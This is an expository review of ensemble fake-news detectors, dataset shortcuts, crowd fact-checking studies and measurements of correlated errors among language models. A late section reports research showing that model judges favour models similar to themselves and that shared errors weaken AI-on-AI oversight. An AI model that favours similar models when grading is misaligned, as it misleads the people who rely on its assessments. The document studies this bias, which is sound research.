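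*Multi-Domain Fake News Detection Exploiting Ensemble Learning Techniques* (Batool, Lo Re and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble of twelve classifiers divided into three groups, or views. Four classifiers judge a news item by its meaning, four by 38 measures of emotion, and four by 18 measures of style. The system averages the probabilities within each view and then combines the three views. On about 2,800 test items, a hard vote of the views was right 74.8% of the time, a soft vote 78.3%, and a soft vote with separate weights for each topic 79.2%. Soft voting got roughly 100 more items right than hard voting, which is probably a real difference. The weights added about 25 more, which may be chance, and they require someone to identify each item's topic. The paper compares the voting rules only with each other and with M3FEND, a neural network for the same task that scored 74.9%, so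 it doesn't show whether combining three views is better than using the best one alone.

### What near-perfect scores show

Scores above 95% are common in this literature. A recent ensemble in *Graph-augmented transformer ensemble framework for robust and scalable fake news detection* made 30 errors on 979 items. There is often an easier way to predict the label than working out which stories are true, so such a score may be less remarkable than it looks.

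Thibault and colleagues looked for easy ways to predict a dataset's labels by giving a random forest only the dataset's 40 most frequent words. The random forest predicted the labels much better than chance on twelve datasets, including CoAID, MM-COVID and ISOT Fake News. In TruthSeeker2023, tweets containing "michigan" or "pfizer" are consistently labelled false, while those containing "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true.

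In a second test, the random forest received only the date of each item, or the first digits of a tweet's identification number, which encode the time. If researchers collect true and false items in different periods, the date reveals the label. This problem was extreme in two collections of tweets, Twitter15 and Twitter16, and serious in three collections of longer articles, BanFakeNews, ISOT Fake News and TI-CNN. A text classifier can benefit even without seeing the date, because the events mentioned in an article indicate when it was written.

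A text's source can also reveal its label. Chen and colleagues assembled their data from eight sources. All 811 texts from one fact-checking collection were fake, while all 70 from CoAID and all 58 from health agencies were genuine. Guessing the more common label for each source would have been right on 82% of the 3,166 texts collected, compared with 75% for always guessing "fake". They also had ChatGPT condense the agencies' long pages into short claims, so ChatGPT's writing style became a sign of a genuine text. More than half of the fake texts contain the word "immune", which hardly ever appears in the genuine ones.

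GPT-4, which was not trained on these labels, classified 82% of the test items correctly, barely better than always answering "fake" (about 81%). A simple classifier based on word frequencies got 89% right. Part of its lead may come from patterns specific to this dataset rather than from better information about COVID, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

In FEVER, the shortcut comes from the way annotators wrote the claims. Soprano writes that they altered sentences from Wikipedia, in some cases changing the meaning. Negation is an easy way to make a sentence false, so words like "not" became a strong sign of a refuted claim. According to *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022), Schuster and colleagues found in 2019 that a system given only the claims did as well as one also given the evidence. If the two were combined in an ensemble, both could be responding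 to the same word on many claims, even though only one is given the evidence.

Images can also give away labels. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) uses an ensemble to measure how much individual items in a multimodal benchmark depend on the text or the image, rather than to score well on the benchmark. Results varied between detectors, so the researchers pooled three image-only detectors, three text-only detectors and three that used both, which made the measurements steadier.

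Random splits hide all of these problems. Patil trained on one part of a collection and tested on the rest, as did Chen and colleagues, so the test items came from the same sources and periods as the training items. If a hoax circulated in twenty versions, most would be in the training set and a few in the test set, and a classifier could recognise the hoax without being able to spot falsehoods in general. DRES may benefit from this overlap more than most systems, because it retrieves similar labelled texts before it votes.

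The difference in scores between datasets also suggests that easy clues help classifiers. Thibault and colleagues found no strong keyword shortcut in LIAR, where the 140 classifiers reached a macro-F1 of only 0.243, against 0.94 or more on the other two datasets. The lack of shortcuts explains only part of this gap, because LIAR also has six labels rather than two and many of its claims lack context.

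### Why members fail together on new material

Voting offers little protection when a shortcut the classifiers share stops working. In a hypothetical benchmark, every true article comes from one news agency and contains its name, and no false article does. Three classifiers with different algorithms all score close to 100% by learning to treat the name as a sign of truth and its absence as a sign of falsehood.

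Now the classifiers receive articles from other publishers. Each flags 90% of the false articles but also 90% of the true ones, because none of them contains the name. If the remaining differences between the classifiers are independent, the majority flags 97% of the true articles. The vote is then right on only 3% of the true articles, compared with 10% for a single classifier, as Condorcet's theorem predicts when each voter is right less than half the time. This problem was not visible on the benchmark, where nearly all the votes were unanimous and correct.

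Bagging would not help, because the agency's name appears in every resampled training set. Boosting would give more weight to the few texts that the name fails to classify, but this would not help if there were no such texts. Training members on different kinds of features would offer more or less protection depending on the features. Members that use style and emotion features may not have the agency's name as an input, but they could learn its house style instead. A member that used only data on how stories spread would be less likely to depend on the same clue, unless the researchers had collected the true and false stories in different ways.

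The obvious tests are to train on some publishers and score on others, or to train on earlier articles and score on later ones. Only a small fraction of the datasets that Thibault and colleagues examined include dates, so most of them can't be used for the second test. Chen and colleagues tried their system on four texts from outside the test set, two genuine and two fake, and it classified all four correctly, but a detector that is right 70% of the time would do that in about one attempt in four.

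Batool and colleagues provide more substantial evidence because they trained and tested the same design on two mixtures of topics. The items in the first were split equally among celebrity gossip, politics and COVID. The second was 76% gossip and 6% politics.

| Voting rule | Gossip, equal mixture | Gossip, 76% gossip | Politics, equal mixture | Politics, 76% gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 57.2% | 74.5% | 92.4% | 75.6% |
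| Soft | 57.2% | 78.0% | 93.0% | 79.1% |
| Weighted by topic | 59.0% | 77.9% | 93.0% | 79.6% |

When gossip dominated the data, accuracy on political news fell by 13 to 17 points under every rule. The paper calls this reduction slight, but it is much larger than any difference between the rules. The second test had only about 170 political items, but the resulting uncertainty of about six points either way is too small to explain the fall. One likely reason is that all twelve members learned patterns that suit gossip and applied them to politics, which no way of counting their votes could correct. The test was also mild because every topic and source appeared in training, so a completely new source could cause a larger drop.

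### Diversity scores and the four-detector trial

Because ensemble members may fail together, a builder might try to select a more diverse group. One simple measure of diversity is the disagreement rate, the share of items on which exactly one of two classifiers is right. Another is the double-fault rate, the share on which both are wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker found in 2003 that such measures predict ensemble accuracy poorly, and Pavlíček and colleagues cite that study to caution against assuming that a mix of different language models will do better. Wood and colleagues later proved that measures of disagreement that ignore the true labels cannot determine how much voting helps.

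In the DRES experiments on fake news, the difficulty score, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.5 between the easiest and hardest representations for over half of the articles. The pool of classifiers was therefore diverse, but combining all 140 was no better than combining ten. Diversity helped only when the system used these differences to choose which classifiers voted on each text.

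Farhangian and colleagues also calculated the score of a perfect selector, one that picks a correct classifier whenever there is one. Its macro-F1 on LIAR would be 0.995, which they take as support for the design. But with 140 classifiers and six labels, at least one classifier would almost always be right even if they all guessed at random, and a perfect selector would still score practically 1. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much better a real selector could become.

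Shortcuts make diversity scores even less reliable. In Patil's test, the two best classifiers were wrong on 3.5% and 3.9% of articles, so they could disagree on at most 7.4%. Any measure of their diversity depends on those few articles, which may be the ones the classifiers could not reliably label from the usual clues. Such a measure cannot show whether the two would make the same mistakes on articles from a new publisher.

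Pavlíček and two colleagues tried to build in diversity by choosing detectors they expected to fail in different ways, a design described in *A pipeline for disinformation annotation using complementary detectors* (2026). One detector checks a claim against evidence, and another stages a tribunal in which language models take opposing roles. Their later paper reports that in a first trial on 300 FEVER claims, a trained combiner beat the best of four detectors, but a majority vote did not. The tribunal also tended to concede under pressure.

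This is the pattern expected in theory when members differ in accuracy or share errors. But the trial is weak evidence, and the researchers called it a shakedown. With only 300 claims, small differences are hard to distinguish from chance. If the combiner and the best detector disagreed on 40 claims, for example, the combiner would have to be right on at least 27 of them, a lead of almost five percentage points, before chance became an unlikely explanation. FEVER's negation clue is another problem. A combiner trained on such claims may learn to give the most weight to whichever detector responds most strongly to words like "not", and would then lose its advantage on claims that people wrote for other purposes.

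## Experiments with lay crowds

Lay raters do not all learn from the same labelled texts, so their mistakes may vary more than those of the classifiers in a typical ensemble. But many of them share news sources, party loyalties and misconceptions, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

### A crowd that read only headlines

Allen, Arechar and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021). Facebook gave them links to 796 articles that its software had picked because they were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or looked likely to be false. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 of the rest at random.

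Three professional fact-checkers read every article in full and researched its central claim. The researchers also recruited 1,128 lay raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each lay rater saw the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles, but not the rest of the text, and spent about 36 seconds on each article. Half of the lay raters also saw the publisher's web domain. Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, such as how true, reliable and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven answers. They then simulated crowds of different sizes by drawing equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans from the people who had rated each article.

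The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62 (0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the others). When they had to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "not sure", all three gave the same answer for 49% of the articles, and each gave a different answer for 9%.

Allen and colleagues used a correlation of 0.62 as the benchmark for the crowd. With the source shown, the average rating of eight lay people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the benchmark. With the source hidden, it took twelve people to get that close (0.57). Crowds of 22 or more that saw the source were significantly above the benchmark, at 0.66. Ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

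The researchers also tested how well the crowd's ratings separated articles that the fact-checkers had labelled true from all the others. The AUC levelled off at about 26 raters, reaching 0.86 with the source and 0.83 without. It was between 0.90 and 0.92 for the 102 articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, but only 0.74 to 0.78 for the other 105. Those 105 articles may be harder for everyone to judge. Their reference verdicts are also less reliable, since replacing one fact-checker could have changed many of them, so the crowd may have been right about some articles it was scored as getting wrong.

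### Why averaging raises a correlation

The crowd did well although its individual members often misjudged headlines. Averaging cancels much of the noise in individual ratings and keeps what the raters have in common. Suppose that every rating has a variance of 1, that each rater correlates at *c* with some outside rating, and that any two raters correlate at *r*. The average of *n* raters still has a covariance of *c* with the outside rating, but its variance is only [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives the correlation of the average:

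$$c_n = c\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}}$$

The fraction has the same formula as the effective number of votes, but *r* is now the correlation between ratings, which includes agreement on correct answers as well as shared errors.

The formula also applies to the fact-checkers, and it shows that the benchmark of 0.62 is too low. That figure is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, while the crowd's score is its correlation with the average of three. Averaging three fact-checkers who correlate with each other at 0.62 multiplies their correlation with any other set of ratings by 1.16. A fourth fact-checker of the same quality would therefore correlate with the average at about 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the best crowd. That crowd would correlate with a single fact-checker at about 0.57.

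Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, found the fairer comparison in the appendix to the headline study. When the crowd and a fact-checker are each scored against a single other fact-checker, the crowd does slightly worse. That is still a strong result for people who spent half a minute on a headline.

The confidence interval for eight raters runs from 0.51 to 0.65, so the test could not rule out a correlation well below the benchmark. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant shift in ratings, although a crowd that rated every article one point too high would accept more false articles at a fixed threshold. And if the crowd and the fact-checkers hold the same false belief, their agreement on it raises the correlation.

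### A harder test on new articles

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) were much less optimistic in *Moderating with the Mob*. Every day they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of low-quality news sites, one leaning left, one leaning right and one with no clear slant. About 90 Americans and six professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. The lay raters received the whole article. In total, they collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 articles.

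The reference verdict was the most common answer among the fact-checkers. *A Modest Ox*, the team's article in Tech Policy Press, gives the main results:

| Who judged | Agreement with the reference verdict |
|---|---|
| One fact-checker, against the others | 72.8% |
| Random or politically balanced crowds | below 63% |
| Crowds with high political knowledge | 64% |
| Best trained combiners of lay answers | 68% (fact-checker on the same articles: 69.4%) |

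In *A Modest Ox*, its December 2021 response to the headline study, the team named three differences that could explain the conflicting results. The team's articles all came from low-quality sites, while Facebook's list included articles from mainstream sites, which lay people find easier to judge. The team's articles were also new, while many of Facebook's were months or years old. Finally, the team's raters read full articles instead of headlines. The team also expected that fact-checkers would have set a higher benchmark if they had phoned sources, as they normally do, instead of relying on internet research.

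Allen, Pennycook and Rand, three of the four researchers behind the headline study, maintained their view in a later review with Cameron Martel, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*. *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, quotes them as expecting lay people's biases and errors to "cancel out" in many contexts. Errors that most raters share would not cancel out. The two teams make similar practical recommendations, since both see crowds as one tool among several, not a replacement for professionals.

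### Testing the explanations

Resnick and colleagues had new raters and four journalists judge 368 articles from both collections, which let them test some of these explanations. Article selection alone does not seem to be a sufficient explanation. On 98 articles from the low-quality sites that Godel and colleagues had used, 19 or more lay raters still predicted a journalist's rating better than three other journalists did. But the journalists agreed less with each other on these articles, so the crowd had a lower benchmark to beat.

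Chance and scoring may account for part of the conflict. With 135 articles, an accuracy of around 65% has a margin of error of eight percentage points either way, so Resnick and colleagues think a gap such as 62% for the crowd and 69% for a fact-checker could easily be chance. The gap of about ten points in the table is harder to attribute to chance. The scoring also differed slightly, because the study scored the crowd against the verdict of the whole panel and each fact-checker against the verdict of the remaining members. A smaller panel gives a noisier verdict, which would make the fact-checker look worse. But the study counted ties as "not misinformation", which could have had the opposite effect.

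Timing remains a plausible explanation, because the new raters judged the articles weeks to months after publication, when corrections were easier to find. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 67 papers with 194,438 participants. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations on average, but fact-checkers had already debunked most of the false items. The difference was smaller in three studies that collected headlines as they appeared, and participants in those studies tended to believe false news more than they doubted true news, the reverse of the usual pattern. Fresh headlines differ from debunked ones in content as well as age, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of timing.

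To control the content, a February 2026 experiment, *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, randomly gave each participant the original headline, a paraphrase or a version with misinformation added. People could tell true from false in current news, rating true versions 3.61 and false ones 2.63 on average on a five-point scale. They did less well under a time limit, which reduced the estimated difference from 1.09 to 0.82 points. The experiment did not vary the age of the news, so it does not settle why the crowds of 2021 performed so differently.

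### Separate searches and shared links

The same study by Resnick and colleagues contains the clearest experimental evidence on how shared evidence limits a crowd. One group of raters only read the article. A second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third reviewed up to four of the second group's links instead of searching, including the favourites of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each article received 54 ratings in each condition, and the researchers scored every crowd by how well it predicted one journalist's rating.

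| Raters' task | One rater's correlation with a journalist | Correlation between raters | Raters needed to match one, two and three journalists | Limit for a very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 0.463 | 0.422 | 8; over 54; over 54 | 0.71 |
| Search for evidence | 0.521 | 0.458 | 4; 8; 16 | 0.77 |
| Review others' links | 0.524 | 0.510 | 4; 14; over 54 | 0.73 |

The last column gives *c*/√*r*, the limit of the averaging formula as the crowd grows. For comparison, one journalist's judgments correlated with another's at 0.65, and the average of three journalists' judgments correlated with another journalist's at 0.73.

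Single raters did about equally well whether they searched for themselves or reviewed links. But those who reviewed the same links agreed more with each other, so averaging their ratings helped less. Even in groups of five, searching separately gave better results in 98.4% of the simulated article sets. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led to correlated errors. This fits Dietrich and List's model of jurors with the same evidence, and averaging helped less here even though the links came from people with different politics.

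Some of the advantage of searching may come from the workers who did it being more diligent to begin with. Only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read and 39% of those who reviewed links.

*The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, a 2025 experiment, supports the view that access to evidence matters. Participants judged news correctly 56% of the time without help. Paying a bonus for correct answers made no significant difference, but accuracy was 18.5% higher when participants could fact-check. A majority vote of 21 people who are each 56% accurate would be right about 71% of the time even if they erred independently, so a platform would need many unaided raters to reach modest accuracy.

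### What political balance cancels

Party loyalty can push many raters in the same direction on the same article, which makes it a source of correlated error. Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of the truth, an offset common to the rater's group and individual noise. A larger crowd reduces only the noise. With two parties, the offsets can be written as *s* + *d* for Democrats and *s* − *d* for Republicans, where *s* is the error they share and *d* the partisan part. If a fraction *q* of the crowd are Democrats, its average rating approaches

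$$\text{truth} + s + (2q-1)\,d$$

In a balanced crowd *q* is one half, so *d* cancels out and *s* remains. Suppose a false article deserves a 2 on a seven-point accuracy scale, Democrats give it a 5 on average and Republicans a 3. Then *s* is 2 and *d* is 1, and a balanced crowd of any size will rate the article 4, which is further from the truth than the Republicans' rating. The shared error *s* could come from a popular health myth or a misleading statistic that both sides find plausible. It also includes what remains when the parties have opposite biases and one is stronger. For example, offsets of +3 and −1 leave an error of 1.

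Allen and colleagues argue that if partisans deliberately distort their ratings, the two sides will probably do so symmetrically and the distortions will cancel out. They add that the United States is unusual in having two camps of roughly equal size. Elsewhere, a simple average could let a majority rate falsehoods about a minority as true.

Pfänder and Altay's results suggest that partisanship mainly makes people too doubtful. Participants were more sceptical of news that favoured the other side, but they showed no significant credulity towards news that favoured their own. Their ability to tell true news from false did not differ significantly between the two. A balanced crowd would therefore treat left-leaning and right-leaning articles alike but slightly underrate both, because each side would doubt the other's. Lowering the threshold for classifying an article as true could correct this.

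*Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, a 2025 preprint, treats the wish to be accurate and the wish to help one's side as separate motives. It shows that, under this assumption, the more political raters may often be the more accurate ones. For instance, when a false post favours the other side, both motives give raters a reason to flag it.

Liberals and conservatives gave fairly similar ratings. Among raters who searched for evidence, the average ratings of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives correlated at 0.88, compared with 0.94 for two random groups of 18. Liberals and conservatives disagreed more about political articles from Facebook's list, where their ratings correlated at 0.69 when raters only read the article and at 0.81 when they searched for evidence.

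Closer agreement between the parties did not always mean better ratings. Liberals and conservatives agreed more closely in the experiment with common links (0.90) than in the one with separate searches (0.88), but large crowds in the common-links experiment predicted the journalists' ratings less well.

The reference verdict may also be politically biased. When raters searched for evidence separately, about two liberals predicted a journalist's judgment as well as another journalist did, while it took five or six conservatives to do the same. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether liberals were better informed about these articles or shared a bias with the journalists. Allen and colleagues also found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. But a crowd of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced crowd of 26, so balancing the crowd lost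 little accuracy even by the fact-checkers' standard.

### Seeing other people's answers

Raters in the headline study worked alone, but on many platforms people can see how others have voted. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this makes a crowd less accurate.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich answer six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, gave five successive estimates for each question and were paid for accuracy. After each round they saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question. Seeing other answers made the estimates much more similar but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. By the error-minus-diversity identity, the typical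 student must have become more accurate.

The students also became more confident, and the true value more often lay near the edge of the group's range of estimates or outside it. The narrow range was therefore not a sign that the estimates were reliable.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached the opposite conclusion for decentralised networks, where no one has much more influence than anyone else. Their participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a dish. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, exchanging estimates made groups more accurate in decentralised networks and less accurate in centralised ones.

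A small example shows how both results can occur. Three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their answers are 100, 160 and 190, so the mean is 150.

- If everyone moves halfway towards the mean, the answers become 125, 155 and 170. They are closer together, but the mean is still 150.
- If the first person is sure of the answer and doesn't move, the new answers are 100, 155 and 170, and the mean improves to 142.
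- If everyone instead moves halfway towards the third person, who is at the centre of the network, the answers are 145, 175 and 190. The mean worsens to 170.

Influence therefore helps the average if better-informed people change their answers less, and harms it if a badly informed person has the most influence. The effect also depends on the starting estimates. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq et al., 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and found that network structure alone does not explain the results. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), a simulation study, concluded that the effect depends on how diverse and accurate a group is before its members interact.

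Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, found that social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation even in one-party groups. Becker cautions in George Washington University's report on the study that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group that wants to stir up controversy might behave differently.

These experiments used numerical estimates, which can move gradually towards the truth, whereas a true-or-false verdict can only stay the same or flip. A more accurate average estimate does not guarantee a more accurate majority verdict. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues conclude in *The Power of the Crowd* that corrective comments from other users can remedy false beliefs but can also mislead.

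Even when influence improves accuracy, it makes the vote count a worse measure of the evidence. If three people rate a post independently and the next 47 copy them, a vote of 50 to 0 contains only three independent verdicts. Readers may still find it convincing. In *Trust the crowd*, a study from May 2026, crowdsourced fact-checks reduced people's confidence in misinformation as effectively as expert ones.

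## Measurements of shared errors among language models

A language model can judge thousands of items, whereas a lay rater might judge 20 articles, so researchers can compare two models' mistakes item by item. Most of these comparisons use exam questions or other general tasks rather than misinformation, but they still give a good idea of how much independent information a panel of models is likely to provide.

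### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on the questions that both got wrong.

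When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random choice, to 100%.

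The chance rates assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. But exam questions often include one especially plausible wrong answer, which even readers with nothing in common might choose. The measure is also useless for true-or-false verdicts, because two wrong verdicts always match. The error correlation is the relevant quantity for those.

Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models agreed most often on their errors. On HELM, the expected agreement rate was 2 percentage points higher if the models shared a developer and 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and higher accuracy in both models added 5. More accurate models therefore agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies had built them.

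Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions and models otherwise err independently and at random. Two models that each know 60% of the answers would then choose the same option on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. For two models that each know 90%, the figure would be 73%, because they make few real mistakes together and most of the questions where both are marked wrong are ones they answered correctly.

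### Correcting for chance agreement

Accurate models also agree simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a similarity measure that corrects for this, called CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models give the same answer if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same average accuracy that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A value of 0 means the two models agree only as often as such independent models would.

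For example, if two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3% of them if their answers were independent. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is 0.147 / 0.347 = 0.42. Unlike the error correlation, this measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This training may make models more alike, but the comparison cannot establish a cause. Wrong answer keys would inflate this measure too, but probably not by much here, because many of these models were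 wrong on around half the questions.

Shared mistakes also mislead a model that checks another model's work. When Kim and colleagues graded models against one model's answers instead of the answer key, models less accurate than the grader were overrated, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

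### Nine judges and about two effective votes

Pairwise comparisons do not show how a whole panel performs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much like checking a claim against a passage. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer was the reference verdict.

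Kohli used 1,000 items from each of four datasets. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two explanations fits a story better, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best member | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
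| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time. The vote was 4.5 points more accurate than that, but almost no better than the best judge. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items on which it was scored, which favours it slightly but could hardly explain a gap of 6.5 points.

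All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimous verdicts were therefore more reliable, but about one in 11 was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges had been independent.

The prediction for independent judges comes from a simulation. Kohli divided the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, and measured how often each judge confused one label with another at each level. The simulation drew each judge's vote separately from those rates. On MNLI, shared difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8% of the 22-point gap between the prediction and the actual panel. But items that people find easy can still be hard for models, so a better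 measure of difficulty might account for more.

Kohli also tried to close the gap by reweighting the votes. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates the judges' accuracy from their agreement, did worse than a simple majority on MNLI (70.7%) and closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI. Weighting each judge by accuracy made almost no difference anywhere. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Leaving out this unstable method, Kohli concludes that reweighting closes at most 11% of the gap and that no weighting scheme could overcome the correlation.

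This conclusion is too strong. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ran from 64% to 72%, so with weights proportional to accuracy, any five judges outvote any four. Such weights can do little except break ties. The log-odds weights that are optimal for independent voters would have differed more. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed almost half of the gap on SNLI. The experiment shows that these methods failed to find the strongest judge, but the votes may have contained more usable information.

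### How much do disputed labels contribute?

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. If 49 annotators choose one label and 48 another, the reference label is close to arbitrary, and nine models that choose the less popular label will all count as wrong. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the sample with the most human disagreement.

Several checks suggest that disputed labels explain only part of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes instead of 2.18. That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.39, a drop of roughly a quarter, though the estimate is rough because there are so few items. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which removes every other source of correlation, and found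 that an average correlation of 0.06 remained.

Near-ties had even less effect. Reversing the reference verdict on all 28 items with an exact tie for first place changed the effective number of votes by at most 1.3%. RewardBench has fixed labels instead of a split human vote, and the correlation there was higher than on any of the other datasets.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators amount to about 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, more than twice as many as the nine models. Kohli drew labels at random from all 100 annotations, so the estimate doesn't account for any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes on many items, and it probably somewhat overstates how independent human panels are.

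### Repeated samples and mixed developers

Li and Hai, who derived the error floor from a model of latent correlation, also measured that correlation. They asked 28 models to approve or reject items in four tasks: 400 claims paired with evidence, 400 solutions to mathematics problems, 357 short programs and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on every item, once with its most likely answer and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

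Repeated samples from one model were nearly copies of each other, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority vote of three reduced the loss by only 0.001. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found the same with up to 30 samples from each of 13 models. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one sample was right rose from 34% with one sample to 54% with 30, but voting captured almost none of this increase. They also prove that, on questions with two answers, voting over any number of samples cannot change accuracy by more than 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.9, the limit is about three percentage points.

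Open-weight models from different families were less alike, with average latent correlations of 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. For voters who are right about two thirds of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.40, very close to Kohli's 0.39, although the two studies used mostly different models and tasks. In the one-factor model, a latent correlation of 0.6 would give voters who are each right 80% of the time an error floor of 14%. But the correlations varied widely between pairs of models, and Li and Hai had to leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything.

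Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce error correlation in these studies. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. After adjusting for accuracy and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs.

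Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that reducing error correlation may not help much. They asked 15 open-weight models for verdicts on true and false claims, and also trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activations to predict whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation on false claims from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

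If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors on those claims have correlation *r*, the rate of false consensus between them is

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Replacing one of two models with a more accurate one can reduce their shared errors more than replacing it with a less correlated one. Suppose that each model accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept 9.8% of false claims, and with 0.26, both accept 8.2%. Replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce the rate to 6.3%.

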